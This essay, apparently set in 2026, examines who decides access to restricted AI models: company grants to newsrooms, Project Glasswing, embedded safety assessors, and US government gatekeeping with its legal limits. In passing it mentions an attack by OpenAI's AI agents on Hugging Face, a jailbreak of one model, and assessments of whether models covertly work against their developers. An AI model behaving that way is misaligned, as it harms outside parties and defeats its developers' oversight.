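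**A neutral person for flagged content.** Courts sometimes appoint a special master, an independent lawyer or retired judge, to separate privileged documents from the rest. Trenga's order mentions this as an alternative to a judge's own review. An AI company and a newsroom could appoint someone similar by contract, who would read flagged prompts and tell the company only whether they showed misuse. The main difficulty is speed, because an attack can do its damage before the review begins. The company could therefore suspend the account immediately and let the neutral person decide whether to restore it. The workload seems manageable. If a system wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 500 overseers each year, the neutral person would review the prompts of ten innocent users. A court could still demand the prompts afterwards, so this arrangement protects sources mainly from the AI company.

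Legislators could create a general privilege for conversations with AI. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff cites, objects that recognised privileges depend on a trusting relationship with a person who owes professional duties. A general privilege could also damage accountability work, because officials and company executives could use it to hide their chats from courts and reporters. The plaintiffs in the *New York Times* case might never have obtained the logs. It would be better to extend source confidentiality and legal privilege to material on an AI company's servers, as the PRESS Act would largely do for journalists. That would protect a file leaked to a reporter, but not a minister's conversation about how to suppress it.

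A newsroom can run a downloadable model on its own computers, or keep the logs from a commercial model in storage it controls. Either choice changes who receives a legal demand for stored prompts.

| Where the prompts are | Who receives the demand | The newsroom's chance to object first |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's servers | The AI company | Only if the company can warn it in time |
| The newsroom's cloud account, encrypted with its own keys | The newsroom, or a cloud company that should have only unreadable data | Good, unless investigators seize the keys |
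| The newsroom's own computers | The newsroom | Good against a subpoena, poor against a search |
| Nowhere, under zero data retention | The AI company, which has no past prompts to give | Seldom needed |

Zero data retention gives the strongest protection of the four, and Legal Tech News' *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive* (2026) argues that every AI system handling law firms' client work should have it. But a laboratory that needs Anthropic's cyber programme to study an activist's phone may have to accept retention.

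The FBI can still seize a laptop that runs a local model. Heppner's documents were in his home, and Natanson lost every device she worked on. But local storage gives a journalist the clearest claim under the Privacy Protection Act, because the journalist plainly possesses the material. The journalist will also usually know about a seizure and can go to court. Encrypting the computer and routinely deleting old prompts would reduce what a search could reveal. Deletion has to stop when a subpoena arrives, because destroying evidence after that can be a crime.

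## How AI companies have chosen which organisations to help

AI companies have been giving outside organisations money, software and access for several years, so there is some record of whom they choose. Newsrooms and charities have mostly received grants and discounted subscriptions to public models, not access to restricted ones. Since October 2026, a few research groups have also started work inside Anthropic, or agreed to work inside OpenAI, to check the companies' safety claims.

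### Grants and discounts for newsrooms and charities

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds local news, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for its models. The charity planned to make grants to about ten newsrooms it already supported, so OpenAI did not choose them. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft committed up to $10 million in cash and credits to a programme at the Lenfest Institute, the nonprofit owner of *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. The programme paid for newsrooms to hire an AI specialist for two years. Lenfest announced the first five newsrooms along with the programme, and one of them was the *Inquirer*. Working through Lenfest distanced OpenAI from the choice, but Lenfest had its own interest in which newsrooms were chosen.

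Google has spent much more on news. Its Digital News Innovation Fund gave European projects about €150 million between 2015 and 2019, and in 2018 the company promised another $300 million over three years through the Google News Initiative. Microsoft announced several smaller partnerships in February 2024. One supported an AI course at the City University of New York's journalism school that working journalists could apply to join.

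The rules for charities have been clearer. OpenAI's People-First AI Fund, which opened in September 2025, accepted applications from US charities with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. That December it awarded 208 of them a total of $40.5 million to spend as they chose. In the same month Anthropic began offering eligible nonprofits up to 75 per cent off its Team and Enterprise plans.

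| Scheme | Value | Who chose the recipients | Open to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the American Journalism Project | $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits | The charity | Grants were for newsrooms it already funded |
| OpenAI, Microsoft and Lenfest | Up to $10 million, including credits | Lenfest | First five named at launch |
| Google's Digital News Innovation Fund | About €150 million | Google staff and a council of mostly outside news figures | Yes, in rounds |
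| OpenAI's People-First AI Fund | $40.5 million in the first round | OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Yes |
| Claude for Nonprofits | Discounts of up to 75% | Anyone who met Anthropic's rules qualified | Yes |

When OpenAI licenses a publisher's articles, it is making a purchase rather than giving aid, and the price depends mostly on the size and quality of the archive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years. A small investigative site has little to sell, and there is no application form for these deals. Some deals combine licensing with aid, such as OpenAI's January 2025 agreement to pay for Axios to open local newsrooms in four American cities.

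None of these schemes was designed to give newsrooms access to restricted models, and the credits and discounts apply to products that anyone can buy. The closest offer in 2026 was OpenAI's subsidised security access for nonprofits. AI companies have also helped governments. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a 40 per cent discount for US government bodies, agreed in October, and a commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme.

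### Project Glasswing's partners

*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave about 50 initial partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders. At the launch, Anthropic named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

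In June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. They worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. A few became known anyway. The telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly, as Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*. SK Telecom's membership drew wide attention only after the White House objected to it. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported only that a small number of Indian organisations were included. By late June, the US government had cleared the next model, Mythos 5, for more than 100 organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos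 AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

None of the publicly named partners is a newsroom, court or watchdog group, though an unnamed partner could be. The June group included nonprofits, but the ones Anthropic described to Bloomberg Law produce code that many other organisations use.

When Apple fixes a flaw, it protects hundreds of millions of people, and by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws. A newspaper can contribute little to this work, however friendly its coverage, so the selection should not be read as punishment of critics. It is less clear how Anthropic chose among the many companies and charities that maintain important software. It does not appear to have published its criteria, and in June it was still working on a formal application programme, Axios reported. Organisations that lobbied unsuccessfully could not compare their cases with those of the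 organisations that got in.

There is a good reason to keep partners' names secret, since thieves could use a list to choose whose accounts to steal. But Anthropic could publish how many organisations of each type applied and how many it refused without naming any, so that outsiders would at least know whether overseers were applying.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies have been more willing to give restricted versions to people who test the models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI gave some outside testers of GPT-5 early versions, versions with fewer safeguards and, where they needed it, zero data retention. In return, the testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. The contract extracts in the post treat even the tester's own work and the contract's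 terms as confidential. Those conditions would be very hard for a newspaper to accept and impossible for a judge who has to give reasons in public.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. His promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

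Anthropic started first. In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's analysis of the risks, but it could remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

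Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture sells services built on Claude, and in December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 staff to use the model, so it has much more to lose than METR if Anthropic is displeased with a report.

OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. The table draws on descriptions of the work by OpenAI and the assessors, including passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

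| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
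| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but not for the assessors' work. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The nonprofit says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

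Critics had the same complaint about the whole programme. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few reporters would let a company they were investigating approve their interviews. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

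Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. The dispute continued into December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

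### Whether chosen overseers go easier on the company

The usual worry about AI companies choosing which newsrooms and watchdogs receive restricted models is that some organisations will soften their criticism of a company to get or keep access. Organisations that have criticised a company, or are about to, may expect it to leave them out. However, they may not expect this, and those that do may not soften their criticism.

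AI companies clearly make these choices themselves. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners, and OpenAI picked its assessors and can reject individual members of their staff. The newsroom grants are a partial exception because intermediaries chose most of the recipients, but OpenAI chose the intermediaries.

A company could soften scrutiny through its choice of overseers, even if none of them changed what they wrote. If 100 qualified groups, 30 of them harsh critics, competed for 20 places, a lottery would admit six critics on average. If the company were half as likely to pick a critic as anyone else, only three or four would get in. No single refusal would look suspicious, which is a reason to publish figures on who applied.

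#### What critics have reason to expect

Technology companies have acted against people who study them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent such research. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech, and X appealed.

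In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of one of them, Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand that included his private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. That is a fair question to ask in litigation, but it does not easily explain why OpenAI wanted messages about a bill. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI opened its $50 million fund for charities at about the same time, so a small nonprofit could reasonably have noticed that the company offering grants could also subpoena it.

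None of these cases involved a restricted model. No AI company is publicly documented to have refused or withdrawn such access because of criticism, though a rejected applicant would seldom learn the reason. The assessors provide some evidence that criticism does not lead to exclusion. Transluce and Apollo both publicly criticised the terms of OpenAI's pilot, and neither has reported losing its place. But both have only just begun, and Transluce hopes for "broader and deeper" access in 2027. Its position will be more awkward if it has a damaging result to publish while negotiating that access.

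#### What funding does to scrutiny

Google's funding of news organisations is the nearest precedent for AI companies helping newsrooms. In *Google, the Media Patron* (2020), Alexander Fanta and Ingo Dachwitz examined how Google's European fund had spent its money and interviewed German news executives and journalists. Most of the money went to established commercial publishers in Western Europe. The interviewees did not report attempts by Google to dictate coverage, but some worried about self-censorship. The interviews are weak evidence either way on whether the funding influenced coverage, because people are bad at recognising their own self-censorship and unwritten stories cannot be counted.

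Car advertising allows a better test because safety recalls happen whether or not newspapers cover them. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Graham Beattie and colleagues, 2021) found that US newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly in the previous two years. Competition from other newspapers reduced the effect. A newsroom that depends on an AI company's grant has a similar reason to avoid offending the company, although a grant is not an advertising contract.

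Think tanks can face pressure through their managers. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google and its chairman's family foundation, parted with a team that had praised a European fine against Google. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, blamed Google's displeasure. New America denied this and blamed his conduct towards colleagues. *The New York Times* published an earlier email in which New America's president warned him that he was "imperiling funding for others". Whatever caused the split, the email shows that a manager can weigh criticism of a donor against funding without the donor having to make a threat.

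The most useful evidence for outside assessment comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports that factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor.

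AI assessors differ from the Gujarat auditors in important ways. Transluce accepts no pay for its pilot, and OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an assessor's results. The assessors also have reputations among researchers who would notice if they hid problems. But the Gujarat auditors had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because an honest report could lose them the next year's contract. An unpaid assessor that hopes to be invited back has a similar but weaker incentive.

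#### Recipients that reported critically anyway

Some news organisations have published critical coverage of AI companies that pay them. The Associated Press signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in 2023. In October 2024 it published an investigation into Whisper, OpenAI's transcription tool, which hospitals were using even though it sometimes invented things nobody had said. The article disclosed the agreement. *The Atlantic* announced its own deal with OpenAI in May 2024 and ran an article the same day that called such arrangements a devil's bargain. Axios, whose local expansion OpenAI pays for, wrote in June 2026 that selective access let OpenAI and Anthropic make money from hacking abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals.

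These are large outlets with other income, and OpenAI wanted their articles. A local paper would find it harder to run the Whisper story if OpenAI funded the salary of its only AI specialist. The examples also cannot show what these outlets would have published without the deals.

For its Whisper investigation, the AP also worked with the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism and chooses reporters through open applications. The center's *AI Accountability Network* has supported 35 fellows in its first four cohorts, each for about ten months, to report on how companies and governments use AI. One investigation it supported, by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo, led Meta to remove 14 Instagram profiles containing AI-generated sexual material involving children. The fellowships don't include access to restricted models, but they show that someone other than an AI company can choose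 who investigates that company.

The evidence suggests that an organisation will probably soften its criticism of a company if it depends heavily on that company and expects to need its help again. It does not show that accepting help makes an organisation useless as a critic. Access to a restricted model could create more dependence than a grant does. A newspaper can replace a $50,000 grant with money from another donor, but a laboratory that investigates spyware may find that only two companies have a model that does what it needs.

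### The companies' case for making the choice

AI companies have a serious case for choosing the users themselves. If an approved user helps somebody attack a hospital, the victims will probably sue the company, and a government may restrict its products. An outside body that chose the user might suffer only embarrassment. The companies have also tested their models for longer than anyone else and know which requests their safeguards miss. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted defenders to start work within days, but a new public body might have taken months to agree on an application process.

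Confidentiality is easier to justify than the redactions may suggest. OpenAI says non-disclosure agreements let it share material with testers that it would otherwise withhold. If METR had published everything it saw at Anthropic, rival developers might have learned how to speed up their own research, which would work against the purpose of a safety assessment.

These arguments justify letting the company set security conditions and refuse applicants that fail them, but they are much less persuasive for letting it choose among applicants that pass. Knowing how a model might help an attacker does not make Anthropic a good judge of which newspaper deserves access, and its fear of liability should be the same for a friendly laboratory as for a hostile one with equal security. Giving a capable critic access also creates a different liability risk, because the critic may find evidence that helps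 somebody sue the company.

A company could keep its power to reject applicants on security grounds but be required to tell them in writing which condition they failed. OpenAI's pilot already includes part of such a procedure. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can publish what OpenAI refused. A rejected newsroom or laboratory has no comparable right, and the committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

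## When governments decide who has access

In the summer of 2026, the US government took over some of the decisions about who may use restricted models. It is now a second gatekeeper for the newspapers and campaign groups that investigate it, and it has a reason to keep them out. Governments already control other things that overseers need, such as press passes and permission to receive foreign money. Lawsuits over those controls show which legal limits have worked.

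### The American restrictions of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

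The order's stated purposes for giving partners early access are promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Another clause tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks, utilities and state and local authorities get such models for cyber defence. A state court might qualify under this clause if it wanted a model to protect its own computers. The order does not mention journalists or civil-society groups.

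On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the directive, which required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including its own foreign employees. The company took both models offline for everyone because blocking only foreign nationals was too difficult.

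The Stimson Center reports that Amazon had alerted the White House that day to a jailbreak of Fable. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Fable 5 was on general sale, so newsrooms and courts lost an everyday research tool. If Anthropic had been able to apply the directive exactly as written, American newspapers could have kept Fable, but their reporters without US citizenship, including many exiles, might have had to stop using it.

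Mythos 5 returned first, for trusted partners that the government did not name. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

By then OpenAI had also restricted a release, limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers on 26 June at the administration's request. The Journal describes these customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" their participation with the government, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

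Later that month CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. But other companies had seen Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon, which gave them a strong reason to agree to requests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the result licensing in practice. According to an analysis on Just Security, a legal site, the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and the order does not invoke one.

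### A list without published criteria

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that on 4 August the administration showed the document to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited learned about it from the press.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review. During that time, developers would limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), also drawing on press reports, adds that the framework covers only closed models that could threaten national security and does not clearly define that threat. An overseer can therefore still run a downloadable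 open model without appearing on any list.

Companies could not find out how to become trusted partners. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said a place on the list might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models were covered and what the rules were for sharing them with foreign governments.

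On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director answered on time, and it said it would need more than the usual 20 days. The group sued on 1 September.

The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index:

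| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | National security; the cyber law; confidential business information |

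Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November, and none appears to have been published since.

The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information. In August, a White House official had told Axios that the framework was unclassified but that the government did not have to "broadcast" it. The two positions may be compatible, since an agency can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but a judge could reasonably ask what changed.

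The 28 messages date from 25 June to 17 September, an average of one every three days. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received for national-security purposes. This suggests that an AI company proposes its customers and officials then clear them. A newspaper would need approval from both, and if it were rejected, it would not know which had refused.

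The risk of theft may justify hiding the partners' names, as it did for Glasswing, but not the criteria for choosing them. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it applies the same test to everyone. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could secretly clear one party's national committee before an election and refuse the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened.

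### European bodies lose access

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing. In June it learned that it could no longer get access, although American members such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase could still use the older Mythos Preview, Techzine reported. The directive did not name that model, so it is unclear whether the government required ENISA's exclusion or Anthropic was being cautious.

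In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Washington was restricting European governments' access to frontier models in the same weeks that several of them joined a US-led agreement on AI supply chains. If an official EU agency can lose access, a European newsroom or a Canadian laboratory that investigates spyware can hardly count on keeping it. RUSI expects such cut-offs to push other countries to develop their own models or use open ones, including Chinese models. For overseers outside the United States, a slightly weaker model that Washington cannot switch off may be the better choice for work that takes months.

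### The government's case

Governments have some advantages as gatekeepers. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has recruited somebody at an applicant's office, or that criminals already control the applicant's network. Neither the AI company nor the applicant could easily discover this. Officials are also responsible for the response if somebody uses a model to attack a power grid. Finally, voters can remove a president, a power they don't have over the head of an AI company such as Anthropic.

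*National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has argued for close collaboration with industry to counter China and protect infrastructure, while warning against overregulation. The order's short review period and voluntary terms fit that position. Some critics accept part of the case. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has the structure a workable system would need, but criticises it for not being mandatory.

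Secret intelligence can justify refusing a particular applicant, but it is a poor reason to hide the general conditions for access, which Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their own programmes. The democratic argument would also be stronger if Congress had passed a law on who may use these models. Elected officials have an interest in weakening their critics, and voters who don't know about it can't punish them.

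### How governments have used press passes

The White House and the Pentagon have both recently tied reporters' access to what the reporters write or ask.

In February 2025 the White House barred the Associated Press from the Oval Office and Air Force One because the agency kept using the name Gulf of Mexico after Trump renamed it the Gulf of America. Officials stated this reason openly and argued that access to the president is a privilege. Two weeks later the White House took over choosing the press pool, the small rotating group that covers the president in confined spaces. The reporters' own association had run the pool for decades.

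The Associated Press sued. In April, District Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the White House does not have to admit any journalists, but that if it admits some, it cannot exclude others for their viewpoint. In June, a divided appeals panel suspended most of his order while the appeal continued. The majority thought the president could probably choose whom to admit to small private spaces such as the Oval Office, even based on viewpoint. The panel left the order in force for larger events in the East Room.

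In October 2025 the Pentagon required reporters to sign an acknowledgement of new rules to keep the badges that let them move around the building. Under these rules, officials could treat a reporter as a security risk for soliciting information that the department had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. The Pentagon said it was protecting sensitive information and its staff. Nearly every major news organisation, including Fox News, refused to sign and gave up its badges. The department then admitted a new group of outlets, many of them friendly to the administration.

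*The New York Times* sued in December. In March 2026, District Judge Paul Friedman struck down the central rules because they were unclear about which ordinary reporting could lead to the loss of a badge and because they discriminated by viewpoint. The Pentagon responded by closing the reporters' work area and requiring escorts throughout the building. In April, Friedman found that the Pentagon had not complied with his order. The government appealed.

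A vetted access programme could similarly require trusted partners to promise not to publish what they learned about a model or the government's use of it. Most newsrooms would have to refuse, and the government could truthfully say it had excluded nobody.

### Foreign-agent and funding laws

Governments have controlled civil-society groups mainly through their money. The table compares three countries.

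| Country | Mechanism | Stated reason | Who lost out | What courts ruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Since 2012, foreign-funded groups engaged in loosely defined "political activity" have had to register as foreign agents and label what they publish. Later laws added media and individuals, and since 2022 "foreign influence" has been enough without any money. | Openness about foreign interference | Independent media and many NGOs. The human-rights group Memorial was ordered to dissolve in 2021 for breaking the labelling rules. | The European Court of Human Rights found violations in 2022 and 2024. Russia has not complied. |
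| Georgia | A 2024 law made NGOs and media register if more than 20 per cent of their income came from abroad. Laws in 2025 added prison terms and required government approval for foreign grants. | Transparency and sovereignty | Groups that refused to register, and those that depended on foreign grants | The Constitutional Court declined to suspend the 2024 law while it considered challenges. |
| India | Groups need a Home Ministry licence, renewed every five years, to receive foreign donations. | Protecting the national interest from foreign influence | Thousands of groups, including Oxfam India and the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank | The Supreme Court narrowed the ban on funding "political" groups in 2020 but upheld tighter controls in 2022. |

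Few of these measures openly ban criticism. Russia's label frightens away partners and advertisers, and the paperwork it requires gives officials many chances to find a violation. India's renewals let the ministry end a group's funding without proving a crime. Annual re-approval of AI access would let a government cut off a group in the same way, particularly if it could refuse without giving reasons.

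The laws could also affect a programme run entirely by an American company. If Anthropic accepted only groups in good standing with their home registry, the Russian authorities could end a group's access by dissolving the group. Free access might count as a foreign donation in India or a foreign grant in Georgia, and so require permission from the government that the group investigates. A company could reduce its reliance on registries by accepting other evidence, but groups would still need legal advice on whether they could accept free access.

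### Legal limits that have worked

The best American precedent is *Sherrill v. Knight*, a 1977 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. The Secret Service had refused Robert Sherrill, a correspondent for *The Nation*, a White House press pass on security grounds it would not explain. The judges required the agency to publish the standard it applied, tell a rejected reporter the facts behind the refusal, let the reporter respond, and give a final written decision with reasons. They did not order the agency to issue Sherrill the pass.

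The standard could be fairly general, such as whether the applicant was a physical danger to the president, and the judges left the agency some discretion over safety. The procedure has still helped reporters. In November 2018 the White House revoked the pass of Jim Acosta, a CNN correspondent, after an argument at a press conference. A judge ordered its return nine days later because the White House had not given him a fair process. In 2020 the appeals court ruled for Brian Karem, a reporter whose pass the White House had suspended for a month, because nobody had warned him that his behaviour at an event could lead to a suspension.

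Viewpoint neutrality, the rule that officials may not exclude people for their opinions, is a stronger protection in principle but harder to use, because officials seldom admit to such a motive. The Associated Press had unusually clear evidence of one, yet an appeals court suspended most of the order it had won while the appeal was pending. Requiring officials to give written reasons makes the rule easier to enforce, because a false or changing explanation can be evidence of bias.

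The speaker of the Hungarian parliament barred journalists from the building for filming outside the permitted areas. In *Mándli v. Hungary* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated their freedom of expression, largely because they had no effective way to contest the ban. In a 2016 case against Hungary, the court accepted that NGOs acting as public watchdogs may in some circumstances have a right to information that the state holds.

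The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 against a Hungarian law that made foreign-funded NGOs register and label themselves. Hungary, which faced possible fines, repealed the law the following year. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia on similar grounds, but Russia ignored the judgment. A favorable ruling therefore helps overseers only if the government still has a reason to obey the court.

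### Applying the limits to a privately owned model

Suppose an American newspaper that covers the Pentagon passes OpenAI's security checks. OpenAI puts it on a proposed access list for an unreleased model, but a government official removes it. Unlike the White House press room, the model does not belong to the government, and OpenAI is the one that ultimately refuses the newspaper access.

If an official used the threat of export controls to keep a critical newspaper off OpenAI's access list, the newspaper could probably sue the official. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. By the same reasoning, the official's threat to OpenAI would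 violate the First Amendment.

Proving it would be much harder. A few weeks after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected a case by people who blamed federal officials for social-media companies' decisions to remove their posts. They could not trace particular removals to the officials, because the companies had their own rules and reasons. OpenAI also has its own reasons to refuse a newspaper. The best evidence would be messages like the 28 that the government has withheld from Protect Democracy.

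*Sherrill* would help less at first, because its protections depended on the White House having opened its press facilities to reporters in general. Nobody has opened the trusted-partner list to newspapers, and an early list of 20 companies is more like the Oval Office than the press room. But the Oval Office is a small space where the president works, while thousands of customers can use a model at once. If the government or an AI company working with it created a category for newsrooms, a rejected newsroom would have a stronger claim to published standards and to reasons for its rejection. Overseers therefore have a legal reason to want a defined category, even one with demanding conditions.

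The AI company might have a stronger case than its customer. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. A company can also complain of retaliation. After a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the other on security grounds. Even a company with ample money and evidence may therefore lose to a national-security argument.

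Export controls are especially hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules that let courts set aside arbitrary agency action. If the June directive relied on that law, as its wording suggests, a newspaper that lost access to Fable would have needed a constitutional claim to challenge it in court.

Foreign overseers are in the weakest legal position. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a laboratory in Toronto could not rely on *Vullo*. European human-rights law would help a newsroom if a European government had asked the company to exclude it, but that law does not bind the US government.

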